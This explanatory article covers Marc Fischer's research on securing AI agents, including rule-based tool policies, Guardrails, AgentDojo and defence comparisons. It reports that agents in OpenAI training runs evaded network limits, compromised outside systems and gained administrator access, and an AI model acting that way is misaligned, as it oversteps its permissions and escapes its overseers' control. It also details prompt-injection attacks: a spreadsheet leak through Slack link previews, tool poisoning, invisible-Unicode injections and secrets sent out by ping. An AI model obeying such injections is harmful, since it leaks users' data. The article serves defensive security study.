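# Marc Fischer on Securing AI Agents

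## Who is Marc Fischer, and what has he said about AI agents?

Marc Fischer is a computer scientist who works on the security of AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools to carry out a task. He co-founded and led Invariant Labs, a spin-off of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which the software security company Snyk bought in June 2025. He and his co-authors argue that a better model or a prompt filter cannot secure an agent on its own. They say developers also need explicit rules about what the agent may do with its tools, enforced by software outside the model.

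### Agents, prompt injection and two kinds of defence

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2024), which Fischer co-wrote, illustrates the problem with an ordinary office task as its main example. A manager asks an agent to read a spreadsheet of customer feedback and reply on the messaging service Slack with a summary of the five most negative comments. The language model cannot open a spreadsheet itself. It outputs a request, known as a tool call, to run a particular tool with particular arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The agent makes one tool call to read the spreadsheet and another to send the message. The ordered record of messages, calls and results is called its trace.

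Suppose now that one of the customers is an attacker. In the feedback form, he writes that the summary must include a web link whose address encodes the contents of the document. The manager's request and the attacker's comment both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection, and this one is indirect because it arrives in data the agent reads. The summary still goes only to the manager, but Slack previews links in messages by default, and fetching the preview sends the document's contents to the attacker's server. Balunović and colleagues extracted documents this way from two widely used agent products, whose providers fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

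Developers can respond by training the model to ignore instructions found in data, adding warnings to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), or running a separate classifier that looks for injections. These model-level defences all depend on a model distinguishing attacks from ordinary text. A system-level defence limits what the agent can do, however the model interprets the text. In the spreadsheet case, a separate program could block any Slack message with link previews switched on once the agent has opened a spreadsheet. The program would not need to recognise the attack, but it would also block harmless messages of the same form.

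The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly since November 2024, when the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and applications called MCP clients, such as the code editor Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Desktop, let agents use them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which Fischer co-signed, compares this arrangement to plugins. Each server also supplies descriptions of its tools for the model to read, so adding a server puts text written by a stranger into the agent's input before the agent opens any documents.

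### From proofs about neural networks to rules for agents

Fischer was looking for guarantees well before he worked on agents. The author page *Marc Fischer* in the CSAuthors database lists at least 33 papers from 2018 to 2025, and most of those up to 2022 concern provable properties of neural networks. (Not every bibliography is reliable here. ML Anthology's *Fischer, Marc* includes five papers on imprecise probability, several of them about chemistry, that belong to a namesake.)

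In that earlier field, the problem was that an image classifier can fail when someone changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers built defences that withstood the known attacks, but new attacks defeated them. *Trust, But Verify*, a 2023 survey of the field by Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues, describes how researchers then moved from defences that had only passed tests to defences with a mathematical certificate. Fischer worked on one of these, randomized smoothing, and his 2025 doctoral thesis extends it to new applications.

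Randomized smoothing classifies an image by vote. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change to the image with Euclidean length less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this safe radius is about 1.16. In practice the program estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence but not certainty. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the change, so the guarantee also covers attacks within the radius that nobody has invented yet.

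Networks with certificates of this kind tend to be less accurate. In 2022 Fischer and colleagues proposed a design that sends each image either to a smoothed network with a guarantee or to a more accurate one without. According to the abstract on co-author Mark Niklas Müller's page in the ETH Zurich Research Collection, one version classified 80.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, but its certified accuracy against changes of length up to 1.0 was 28.2%.

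By 2023 he was also working on controlling language models, mainly with Luca Beurer-Kellner, then a doctoral student at ETH, and Martin Vechev, a professor there. Their best-known project is LMQL, a programming language for querying language models. A developer can state constraints on the output, and the software enforces them during generation by allowing only sequences of tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) that meet them (Snyk Labs, 2025). A developer who needs a number can ask for one in the prompt, which often works. With a constraint, the software rules out every continuation that is not a number, though the number the model produces may still be wrong.

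The 2024 paper on agents applies similar reasoning to actions. Balunović and colleagues object that detectors fail on injections unlike those in their training data, a complaint similar to the one Kumari and colleagues record about early defences for image classifiers. Balunović's group dismisses the existing methods as "best-effort approximations to a security problem that requires strict guarantees". They present their own method as an extension of program analysis, which establishes what a program can and cannot do, and aim for a guarantee that holds whatever text the agent reads. Like the image certificates, which cover only changes within a set radius, this guarantee is conditional, because the security policy (the set of rules that the software enforces) covers only behaviour that somebody thought to forbid.

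Invariant Labs tried to turn this research into products. Fischer (2024) announced in *ETH Spin-Off* on 12 August that the company had become an official ETH spin-off and would apply the founders' work on securing and controlling AI systems to agents. Its team page lists Fischer as chief executive, Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer, and Vechev and another ETH professor, Florian Tramèr, as advisors. Snyk announced its purchase of the company on 24 June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported that the price was undisclosed.

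### What he has said in his own name

Fischer has said little about agents under his name alone. His most quoted statement is in Snyk's (2025) press release announcing the acquisition, where he calls agents "a powerful new class of software" and says that they, especially autonomous ones, demand "greater oversight and stronger security guarantees than traditional approaches". SiliconANGLE printed a different version, spelling his name "Marc Fisher", in which he says that this new type of software needs new approaches to provide strong guarantees. In the first version he calls for more protection than older software gets, and in the second for new ways of providing it. He doesn't mention rules on tool use or the limits of model training in either. From these press quotations alone, a reader could hardly tell his position from any other security vendor's. Both versions include the word "guarantees",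 which links them to his research.

Fischer describes his view of AI agents in the abstract of his talk "Securing Real-World AI Agents", for an AI meetup in Zurich. Meetup gives the date as Friday 28 November, which must be 2025, since he is listed as a Snyk speaker and the date fell on a Friday that year. He describes agents as a shift from predictable, deterministic systems to non-deterministic components. He sees this as most serious where agents have autonomy and a connection to sensitive systems, such as in coding environments. He says that he and his colleagues have attacked and secured such agents, and have done extensive red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) against MCP systems. He also promises a framework for protection, but the abstract does not describe it.

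The point about predictability explains why he thinks traditional security methods fall short. Programmers determine how a conventional program combines its functions, and a tester can examine those combinations before release. An agent chooses its next tool while running, partly based on text it has just read. In a post that Fischer co-signed, Invariant Labs (2025) concluded that a security analysis therefore has to consider every possible combination of the available tools. For an agent with twenty tools, that is more than a million combinations.

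Snyk also advertised a 2025 webinar on the acquisition, *Preparing to Secure the Future of AI*, and listed "Marc Fisher" among the presenters. The topics included tool poisoning (hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description) and security incidents involving MCP servers. Neither the talk nor the webinar seems to have a public transcript, and most of his views on record are in pieces he co-wrote.

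### Who signed what

Fischer's joint work on agents consists of research papers and company posts. Besides the 2024 policy paper, he co-authored AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents and defences against them, and a 2025 paper on design patterns for building agents so that injections can do less harm. He also co-authored the post announcing Invariant Labs' release of Guardrails, its system for enforcing rules on agents, and the posts on tool poisoning and on toxic flows, which are sequences of tool uses that lead to a security violation such as a data leak. His most recent agent paper, *CommandSans* (2025), is about removing instructions from the data that tools return.

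Two well-known pieces do not carry his name. The first, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), demonstrates a leak of private data from the code-hosting site GitHub. The second, Snyk's ToxicSkills audit (2026), reviews the security of agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for using tools and other resources. The names below come from the works themselves, Beurer-Kellner's publication list and, for ToxicSkills, Plushcap's *Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads*.

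| Date | Work | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Balunović and colleagues, policy paper | Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer, Vechev |
| 2024 | AgentDojo | Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer, Tramèr |
| April 2025 | Invariant Labs, tool poisoning | Beurer-Kellner, Fischer |
| April 2025 | Invariant Labs, Guardrails | Fischer with colleagues |
| May 2025 | Invariant Labs, GitHub exploit | Milanta, Beurer-Kellner |
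| June 2025 | Design patterns paper | Fischer and 13 others |
| July 2025 | Invariant Labs, toxic flow analysis | Beurer-Kellner, Milanta, Fischer |
| October 2025 | *CommandSans* | Das, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer, Baader |
| February 2026 | Snyk, ToxicSkills | Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii, Milanta, Nielsen, Sarkar, Tal |

Fischer is not the first author of any of the four papers. The design patterns paper lists its fourteen authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who contributed most, but in the policy paper a note credits Balunović and Beurer-Kellner with equal contributions and Fischer comes third. Beurer-Kellner's name appears in every row of the table that has a full list of signatories. When Hacker News readers discussed the tool poisoning attack in April 2025, in the thread *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, the user lbeurerkellner replied and called himself the author of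 the post. The wording of the joint texts may therefore often be Beurer-Kellner's. Fischer still committed himself to their claims by signing them, and it is fair to call those claims his as long as the co-authors are also credited.

The bluntest statement of the position people associate with Fischer is in the GitHub post, which he did not sign. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write there that security measures "must be implemented at the system level, complementing model-level safeguards". Fischer very probably agrees, because he was chief executive of the company that published the post, and two months later he co-signed the toxic flow post, which uses the same exploit as an example.

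Fischer is less closely connected to ToxicSkills. Its six signatories include every staff member on Invariant's team page except him, and he is also not named on the three 2026 papers on Beurer-Kellner's publication list. His latest public affiliation appears to be Snyk, which Meetup lists for the November 2025 talk. It is unclear whether he still works there.

Invariant Labs sold, and Snyk now sells, the kind of protection that Fischer recommends. The tool poisoning post lists Invariant's own products among its remedies, and TechIntelPro's *Snyk Launches Agent Security Solution to Protect Full AI Lifecycle* (2026) reports that Snyk launched another agent security product in March 2026. Claims about how well the products work therefore deserve more scrutiny than claims about the attacks, which outsiders can try for themselves. Guardrails is at least open source, so anyone can inspect how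 it enforces its rules.

Fischer works on model-based defences as well as system-level ones. In CommandSans, he and his co-authors use a trained model to find instructions in the text that a tool returns and delete only those words, so the agent can carry on with the rest. Across five benchmarks, they report that attacks on leading models succeeded 7 to 19 times less often, though some still worked. By the standard of the 2024 paper, this is a best-effort method, because it depends on a model recognising instructions. They favour it because it adds little delay and does not halt the agent, and they believe developers will not adopt a defence without these qualities, even with real attacks under way.

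## Why does he think a safer model is not enough?

Across joint papers and posts from 2024 and 2025, Fischer argues roughly that an attacker can word an injection in any number of ways, so a model or detector that learned from known injections will miss some new ones. Attackers also rewrite failed injections until one works. Whether an action is harmful often depends on the rules of the organisation using the agent, which a general-purpose model has never seen. He therefore calls for limits that hold even when the model decides wrongly.

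### Injections that a detector has never seen

Balunović and colleagues support the point about new wordings with an example from 2024, when Riley Goodside found that attackers can write instructions in Unicode characters that models read but people cannot see. Existing detectors had no examples of this in their training data, so Balunović's group expected them to miss all such attacks.

The group also tried a detector from the security company Protect AI on the spreadsheet attack, which leaks a document through Slack's link preview. The detector classified five rows of customer feedback. It flagged a harmless compliment that also mentioned a token (a short code), with a score of 0.9914. It passed the row containing the planted instruction as safe, with a score of 0.5896. It got the other three rows right.

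Five rows can illustrate a weakness but are too few to show how common it is. The detector also missed the injection only narrowly. If the score is the detector's probability for the label it chose, a stricter threshold would have caught the injection, but the detector would still have flagged the compliment by mistake.

### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had published a larger test, *AgentDojo*, a month before the policy paper. Fischer helped to build it. *AgentDojo* simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Across the four there are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The software pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 security test cases. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks and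 9 attacker goals, so it contributes 144 cases.

Ordinary code scores each run. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a function inspects the simulated environment after the run to see, for instance, whether the agent sent an email or transferred funds. The designers decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

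AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when it is not under attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no side effects from the attack. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers need the utility figures because an agent that refuses to do anything would score perfectly on security.

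The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Even without an attack, every model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. The researchers' main attack was a message saying that the agent had to do the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it named both the model and the user correctly. (The paper's introduction gives a success rate below 25% against the best agents, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.) In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of the text that the agent read, the rate was 92%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

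The team then added defences to GPT-4o. A Protect AI detector raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. A cruder method cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it would need, and the software switched off the rest. An agent that only has to summarise emails then has no tool for sending them. The method fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something, or when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the test cases.

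*AgentDojo* said that stopping stronger, adaptive attacks would probably take major breakthroughs in models' ability to tell instructions from data, so it did not treat limits on tools as the whole answer. In the summer of 2024 Fischer put his name to both that paper and another that dismissed existing model-level defences as best-effort. Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it.

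### Attackers who adapt

The AgentDojo attacks were mostly fixed texts, but a real attacker can study a defence and keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way. The defences were meant to stop prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

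Their automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, try them on the defended system, score the results and use the scores to produce better candidates. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the candidates, as in a genetic algorithm. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

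One of the defences was prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after outside data to keep the model focused on it. Debenedetti and colleagues had tested it in 2024 and doubted that it would withstand adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this, measuring attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% with their adaptive search. A successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before the user's request. Repeating the request did not help because the injection did not contradict it.

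More than 90% of attacks got past Protect AI's detector. One was a note saying that a new company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. The wording doesn't look like an attack, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The search could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Few criminals would have both advantages, although the human competitors also succeeded with less information. Florian Tramèr, an advisor to Invariant Labs and a co-author of AgentDojo, was one of the main contributors, so the study isn't fully independent of Fischer. But most of the other authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which would benefit greatly if model-level defences were enough.

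The study strongly supports the claim that attackers can get around model-level defences. It offers no direct evidence that system-level defences work better, because none of the 12 defences set in advance what the agent was allowed to do.

### Harm depends on the organisation

Another difficulty is that the note about deleting a file could be the real policy in some companies, where an agent would be wrong to ignore it. Invariant Labs made a similar point in its April 2025 post announcing Guardrails, which Fischer co-signed. According to the post, securing agents now takes a "complex, organization-specific set of rules" as well as a check for malicious prompts. One example rule blocks an email if the agent has read personal data and the recipient is outside the company, but allows the same email to a colleague. A model can't determine from the text alone which of the two emails the company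 permits.

This part of the argument would hold even if a model ignored every injection. If the company wrote its rules into the system prompt, whether the model applied them in a given case would still depend on its judgement, and an attacker could try to persuade it to make an exception.

### Giving up on the agent that can do anything

By June 2025 Fischer and 13 co-authors had moved from testing defences to asking which agents developers can build safely. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They recommend limiting what agents can do. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must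 not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings.

The paper describes six ways to build an agent on this principle. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent writes down its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss. The agent plans to read today's calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. The software carries out only those two steps. An attacker who has planted instructions in a calendar invitation can't add a third step, and he can't redirect the email because the plan already contains the address.

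An attacker can still change what the email says. The boss might receive a false schedule, so this pattern alone does not fully meet the guiding rule. The protection also depends on which tools are in the plan. If an agent plans only to search for files and move them, an injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

The main drawback is that the agent can't revise its plan after seeing a result, as many useful agents do when the result isn't good enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that answers questions from a company database. In their safer design, generated code processes the query results and the language model never sees them, so text in the database can't inject instructions into the model. But the model also can't check whether the results answer the question and write a better query if they don't. For the email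 and calendar assistant, they expect little loss on most tasks, because the choice of steps there should rarely depend on what a stranger has written.

Other patterns isolate the data more strictly. For example, an agent collecting this month's invoices can send each file to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no. At worst, a malicious file is then mistaken for an invoice. This only works for jobs that can be split into small questions with restricted answers. Open-ended requests to investigate and fix a problem can't be split this way, and they are a large part of why people want agents.

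### Models have become much harder to inject

The best counterargument is that the models have improved. The Decoder reported, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's published report on its tests of the model), that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6. About 0.05% of direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded against the Sol version. Indirect attacks, which matter more for agents, succeeded on average between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version.

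These tests differ from AgentDojo, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the improvement is large, and the success rates from 2024 are too outdated to support Fischer's position today.

Extra safeguards can reduce the risk further. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. Its older safeguards only reduced the rate to 7.6%, so the benefit depends heavily on which safeguards a developer adds.

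A model's resistance to attack also varies with the setting. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that had read only the coding result would have badly underestimated its risk when the model used a graphical interface.

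Not every new model has been an improvement. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections, and it notes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The setback was probably modest, since Mythos 5 scored 2.6% on the Gray Swan test, well below Opus 4.8.

Even a perfect score on the 129 browser scenarios leaves some doubt. If they were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers look for attacks that work instead of sampling at random, and they can send the same text to many agents. At a 3% success rate, an injection that reached 1,000 agents would succeed about 30 times. That is only arithmetic, however, and TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not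 the probability of a breach in real use.

How much the remaining few per cent matter depends on what the agent can do. They may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public web pages and has no access to private data. But if the agent can transfer money, an attacker can retry with little effort and needs to succeed only once. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* about using a model as a gatekeeper: if it correctly refuses access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. They also say that hardening a component is valuable but rarely sufficient on its own.

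The evidence supports the claim that model-level defences are not sufficient alone, at least where a single failure would do serious harm. It does not show that they are useless. Going from 8.0% to 1.4% removes more than four fifths of the successful attacks, and Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, still called detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. The design patterns paper similarly says that detectors make attacks harder but can't guarantee that they stop every one. The 2024 policy paper was more dismissive in tone, and the later work is more convincing on this point.

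The AI industry has also moved close to this position. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to rely on detection alone and to set fixed limits on an agent's tools and actions that are enforced outside its reasoning. It also recommends classifiers, because fixed limits alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much usefulness to give up for a guarantee, and the answer will be different for a bank than for a hobbyist.

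### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further than Fischer. Its authors, who work at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, want developers to assume that the model might do anything, as an operating system assumes of any program it runs. A separate component, the reference monitor, checks every action the model requests against a policy before allowing it. The authors cite Guardrails as one of several systems that can give strong guarantees if the policy is correct.

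Fischer's joint papers are mostly about injection, in which outsiders plant text for an agent to read. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the monitor should block a forbidden action whether it results from an injection, an ordinary error or a model pursuing its own goals. The paper also assumes that the model may attack the monitor. On this view, making a model more resistant to injection is not enough, because that addresses only one of the causes.

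As evidence, they examine eleven real attacks on agent products and find that information flowed where it should not have in all of them. In one, a code file contained a malicious instruction for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and send them out through the network command ping. The product asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ping was on the list of exceptions. They argue from such cases that proper system-level controls could have prevented the attacks, but this is a judgement made in hindsight, and nobody has rerun the attacks against the controls they propose. The ping case also shows that a system-level control can miss a way to send data out.

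They take seriously the objection that a capable enough model will break out of any confinement. In an incident at OpenAI, agents in internal training and evaluation runs got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. Some of the agents' model-level safeguards had been switched off. Without direction from an outside attacker, they compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The authors reply that the confinement was incomplete because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and nothing checked those requests.

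This diagnosis is fair but sets a demanding standard, because one overlooked service was enough to defeat the controls at a leading AI company. The authors still prefer explicit policies to a model's judgement, because people can read the policies, check them against a specification and tighten them without undoing earlier protections. They concede that nobody yet knows how to verify that a written policy captures what the user wanted, which is also a problem for Fischer's rules.

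## How would explicit rules on tool use work, and where do they fail?

Fischer's rules first appeared in the 2024 policy paper, where Balunović and colleagues describe a "security analyzer", a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, the analyzer compares the trace with a list of forbidden patterns.

### How the analyzer checks a rule

The trace is a sequence t = (t₁, …, tₙ), and each element is a user message, an agent message, a tool call or a tool output. A tool call enters the trace when the agent announces it, so the analyzer can examine the call before it has any effect.

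A rule consists of a set of variables V, which stand for elements of the trace, and a set of conditions C on those variables. The rule fires if some assignment of trace elements to the variables satisfies every condition. The analyzer tries the possible assignments and returns a list of errors. If the list is empty, the call goes ahead.

Most conditions are simple comparisons, such as whether a call uses a particular tool. The flow operator (→) adds a condition about order. The condition a → b holds if b occurs at some point after a in the trace.

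The rule against the Slack leak has two variables, *out* and *call*. It applies when *out* is the output of a tool that reads Google Sheets or Google Docs, *call* is a Slack message with link previews switched on, and *out* → *call* holds.

| Element | Kind | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t₁ | User message | Summarise the feedback and send it to me on Slack |
| t₂ | Tool call | Read the spreadsheet |
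| t₃ | Tool output | The customers' comments, including the attacker's |
| t₄ | Tool call | Send a Slack message, link previews on |

The only tool output is t₃, so *out* must be t₃. *Call* could be t₂ or t₄, but t₂ fails because it is not a Slack message and comes too early. Choosing t₄ satisfies all three conditions, so the rule fires and the software does not send the message.

The rule fires however the attacker phrases the injection, because t₃ is still the output of a spreadsheet tool and t₄ is still a Slack message with previews on. None of the conditions refers to the wording of the comments.

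According to Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024), a post that Fischer co-signed, the software can return the error to the agent or ask a person to confirm the action. An agent that gets the error can resend the message with previews off, which the rule allows. This stops the automatic leak, but the message may still contain the attacker's link, and the manager could leak the document by clicking on it.

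### Guardrails

Invariant Labs' Guardrails enforces rules of this kind through a proxy called Gateway, which carries the agent's traffic with its model and its MCP servers. A developer installs Gateway by changing the web addresses the agent connects to. Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway* explains that the proxy intercepts each call to the model, together with the agent's current context, and applies the rules before passing the call on, then applies them again to the model's reply.

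The rule language looks like Python and was inspired by Open Policy Agent, a policy language for cloud systems. Example rules in the release post forbid emails to a named person, block generated code that uses Python's risky *eval* function and stop an agent that keeps repeating a status check. Developers can also write their own conditions as Python functions or use built-in detectors for personal data, secret keys and copyrighted code.

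A proxy can only check what passes through it. If a coding agent runs a script that opens its own network connection, Gateway can check the call that starts the script but not the traffic on that connection.

### What the guarantee covers

In the paper's abstract, Balunović and colleagues guarantee only that an action the analyzer approves violates none of the policy's rules. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a more theoretical paper from 2026, also limits its guarantee, using "certified" to mean either enforcement relative to fixed conditions or a bound on risk under stated assumptions, "not universal semantic safety".

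Fischer's rules can provide such a guarantee only under three conditions, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it uses must be accurate. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user intended.

### Order is a crude stand-in for influence

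The flow operator records that one thing came before another, even if the first didn't influence the second. If the manager's agent reads a spreadsheet in the morning and later in the same session sends the team a restaurant link with a preview, the rule blocks that message too.

This caution makes sense because a model's output can depend on anything in its context, and nobody can reliably trace which words affected it. But a rule based on order can also miss a real leak. If an agent copies a spreadsheet into a note and a new session later reads the note, the new trace has no record of the spreadsheet, so the rule does not fire.

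Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured the drawbacks of this kind of caution. Their system at Microsoft, FIDES, gives data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When data is combined, the restrictions from every source apply. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. One policy allows consequential actions only if no untrusted data influenced them, and another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient may read its contents. Costa and colleagues say that an extended version could also enforce the policies of Balunović's group.

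In a basic agent, the labels on each action depend on everything the model has read so far. One untrusted email can therefore block most useful actions for the rest of the run, much as an order-based rule would. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model, which sees only a variable name. The model can tell a tool to send the variable's contents, or ask a separate model without tools to summarise them. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

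| Environment | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office suite | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Bank | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. Without protection, 152 attacks had succeeded. But the basic agent lost more than half of its usefulness on the banking tasks and most of it on the Slack tasks, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. Travel was an exception because the policies allowed many of its tools even after the agent had read untrusted data. The main problem for FIDES there was that GPT-4o had trouble handling variables, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Newer models would probably do better still, but they cannot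 recover all of the lost usefulness, because some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES had moved from research into the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft acknowledges two weaknesses in the post. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats that tool's data as trusted and public, which silently removes protection. And once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that item.

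FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, records which earlier events each action may depend on. This helps most when several agents work at once, because a single sequence of events is then not very informative. The 2024 paper had left systems with several agents to future work. Comparing similar systems, Palumbo and colleagues credit Guardrails with an expressive language and deterministic enforcement, but not with tracking causal dependencies or supporting multiple agents.

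They also tested a more selective policy on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. It checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, so the agent can sometimes act after reading untrusted text. All configurations also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks under this policy, compared with 33.2% under their version of the FIDES policy and 83.7% with no policy. Both policies cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to below 1%. Their version of FIDES seems to have used the labels without the hidden variables, so the 33.2% probably understates what the full system can do. The comparison still suggests that better rules can recover much of the lost usefulness without giving up much security.

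### Rules that depend on a detector

The policy language uses a classifier for conditions that simple code can't judge, such as whether a document contains personal data. The analyzer still applies the rule strictly, but the guarantee covers only what the classifier recognises. Fischer's group had criticised defences that rely on detecting injections for the same kind of weakness.

How much this matters depends partly on which text the detector checks. The Guardrails rule against emailing personal data to outsiders checks the text a tool returned, so an attacker can't evade it by telling the agent to encode the data before sending it. A rule that scans only outgoing messages for secret keys could miss an encoded key.

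*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) offers a way to account for the errors. In its example, an agent removes sensitive material from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, sensitive material from A remains after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that the agent sends out sensitive material from either file is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

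But the events may be related. The tool might fail only on files like A, which raises the first risk to 0.1. A and B might also never leak together, so the two risks add up to 0.3. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 0.3 or more would wrongly allow the transfer if it assumed independence. Similarly, running a redaction tool twice may not help, since it can miss the same name both times.

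Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for complicated traces, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional fact. The researchers calculate an upper bound instead. On 197 recorded sequences of terminal commands, their method blocked every transfer whose worst-case risk exceeded a 50% limit. The best alternative that turned each probability into a yes or no blocked 70.2% of them. The average check took about a fifth of a second.

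These results test the calculation more than they test protection against real leaks, because the researchers generated the detectors' probabilities at random. The bound can also drift towards 100% on long traces, and the monitor would then block everything. The most serious limitation for Fischer's purposes is that the method assumes attackers cannot cause the detector's errors. Attackers do try to, and Nasr and colleagues showed how often they succeed against injection detectors. The method is therefore better suited to accidental failures, or to detectors that read only text an attacker can't influence.

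### Rules with mistakes in them

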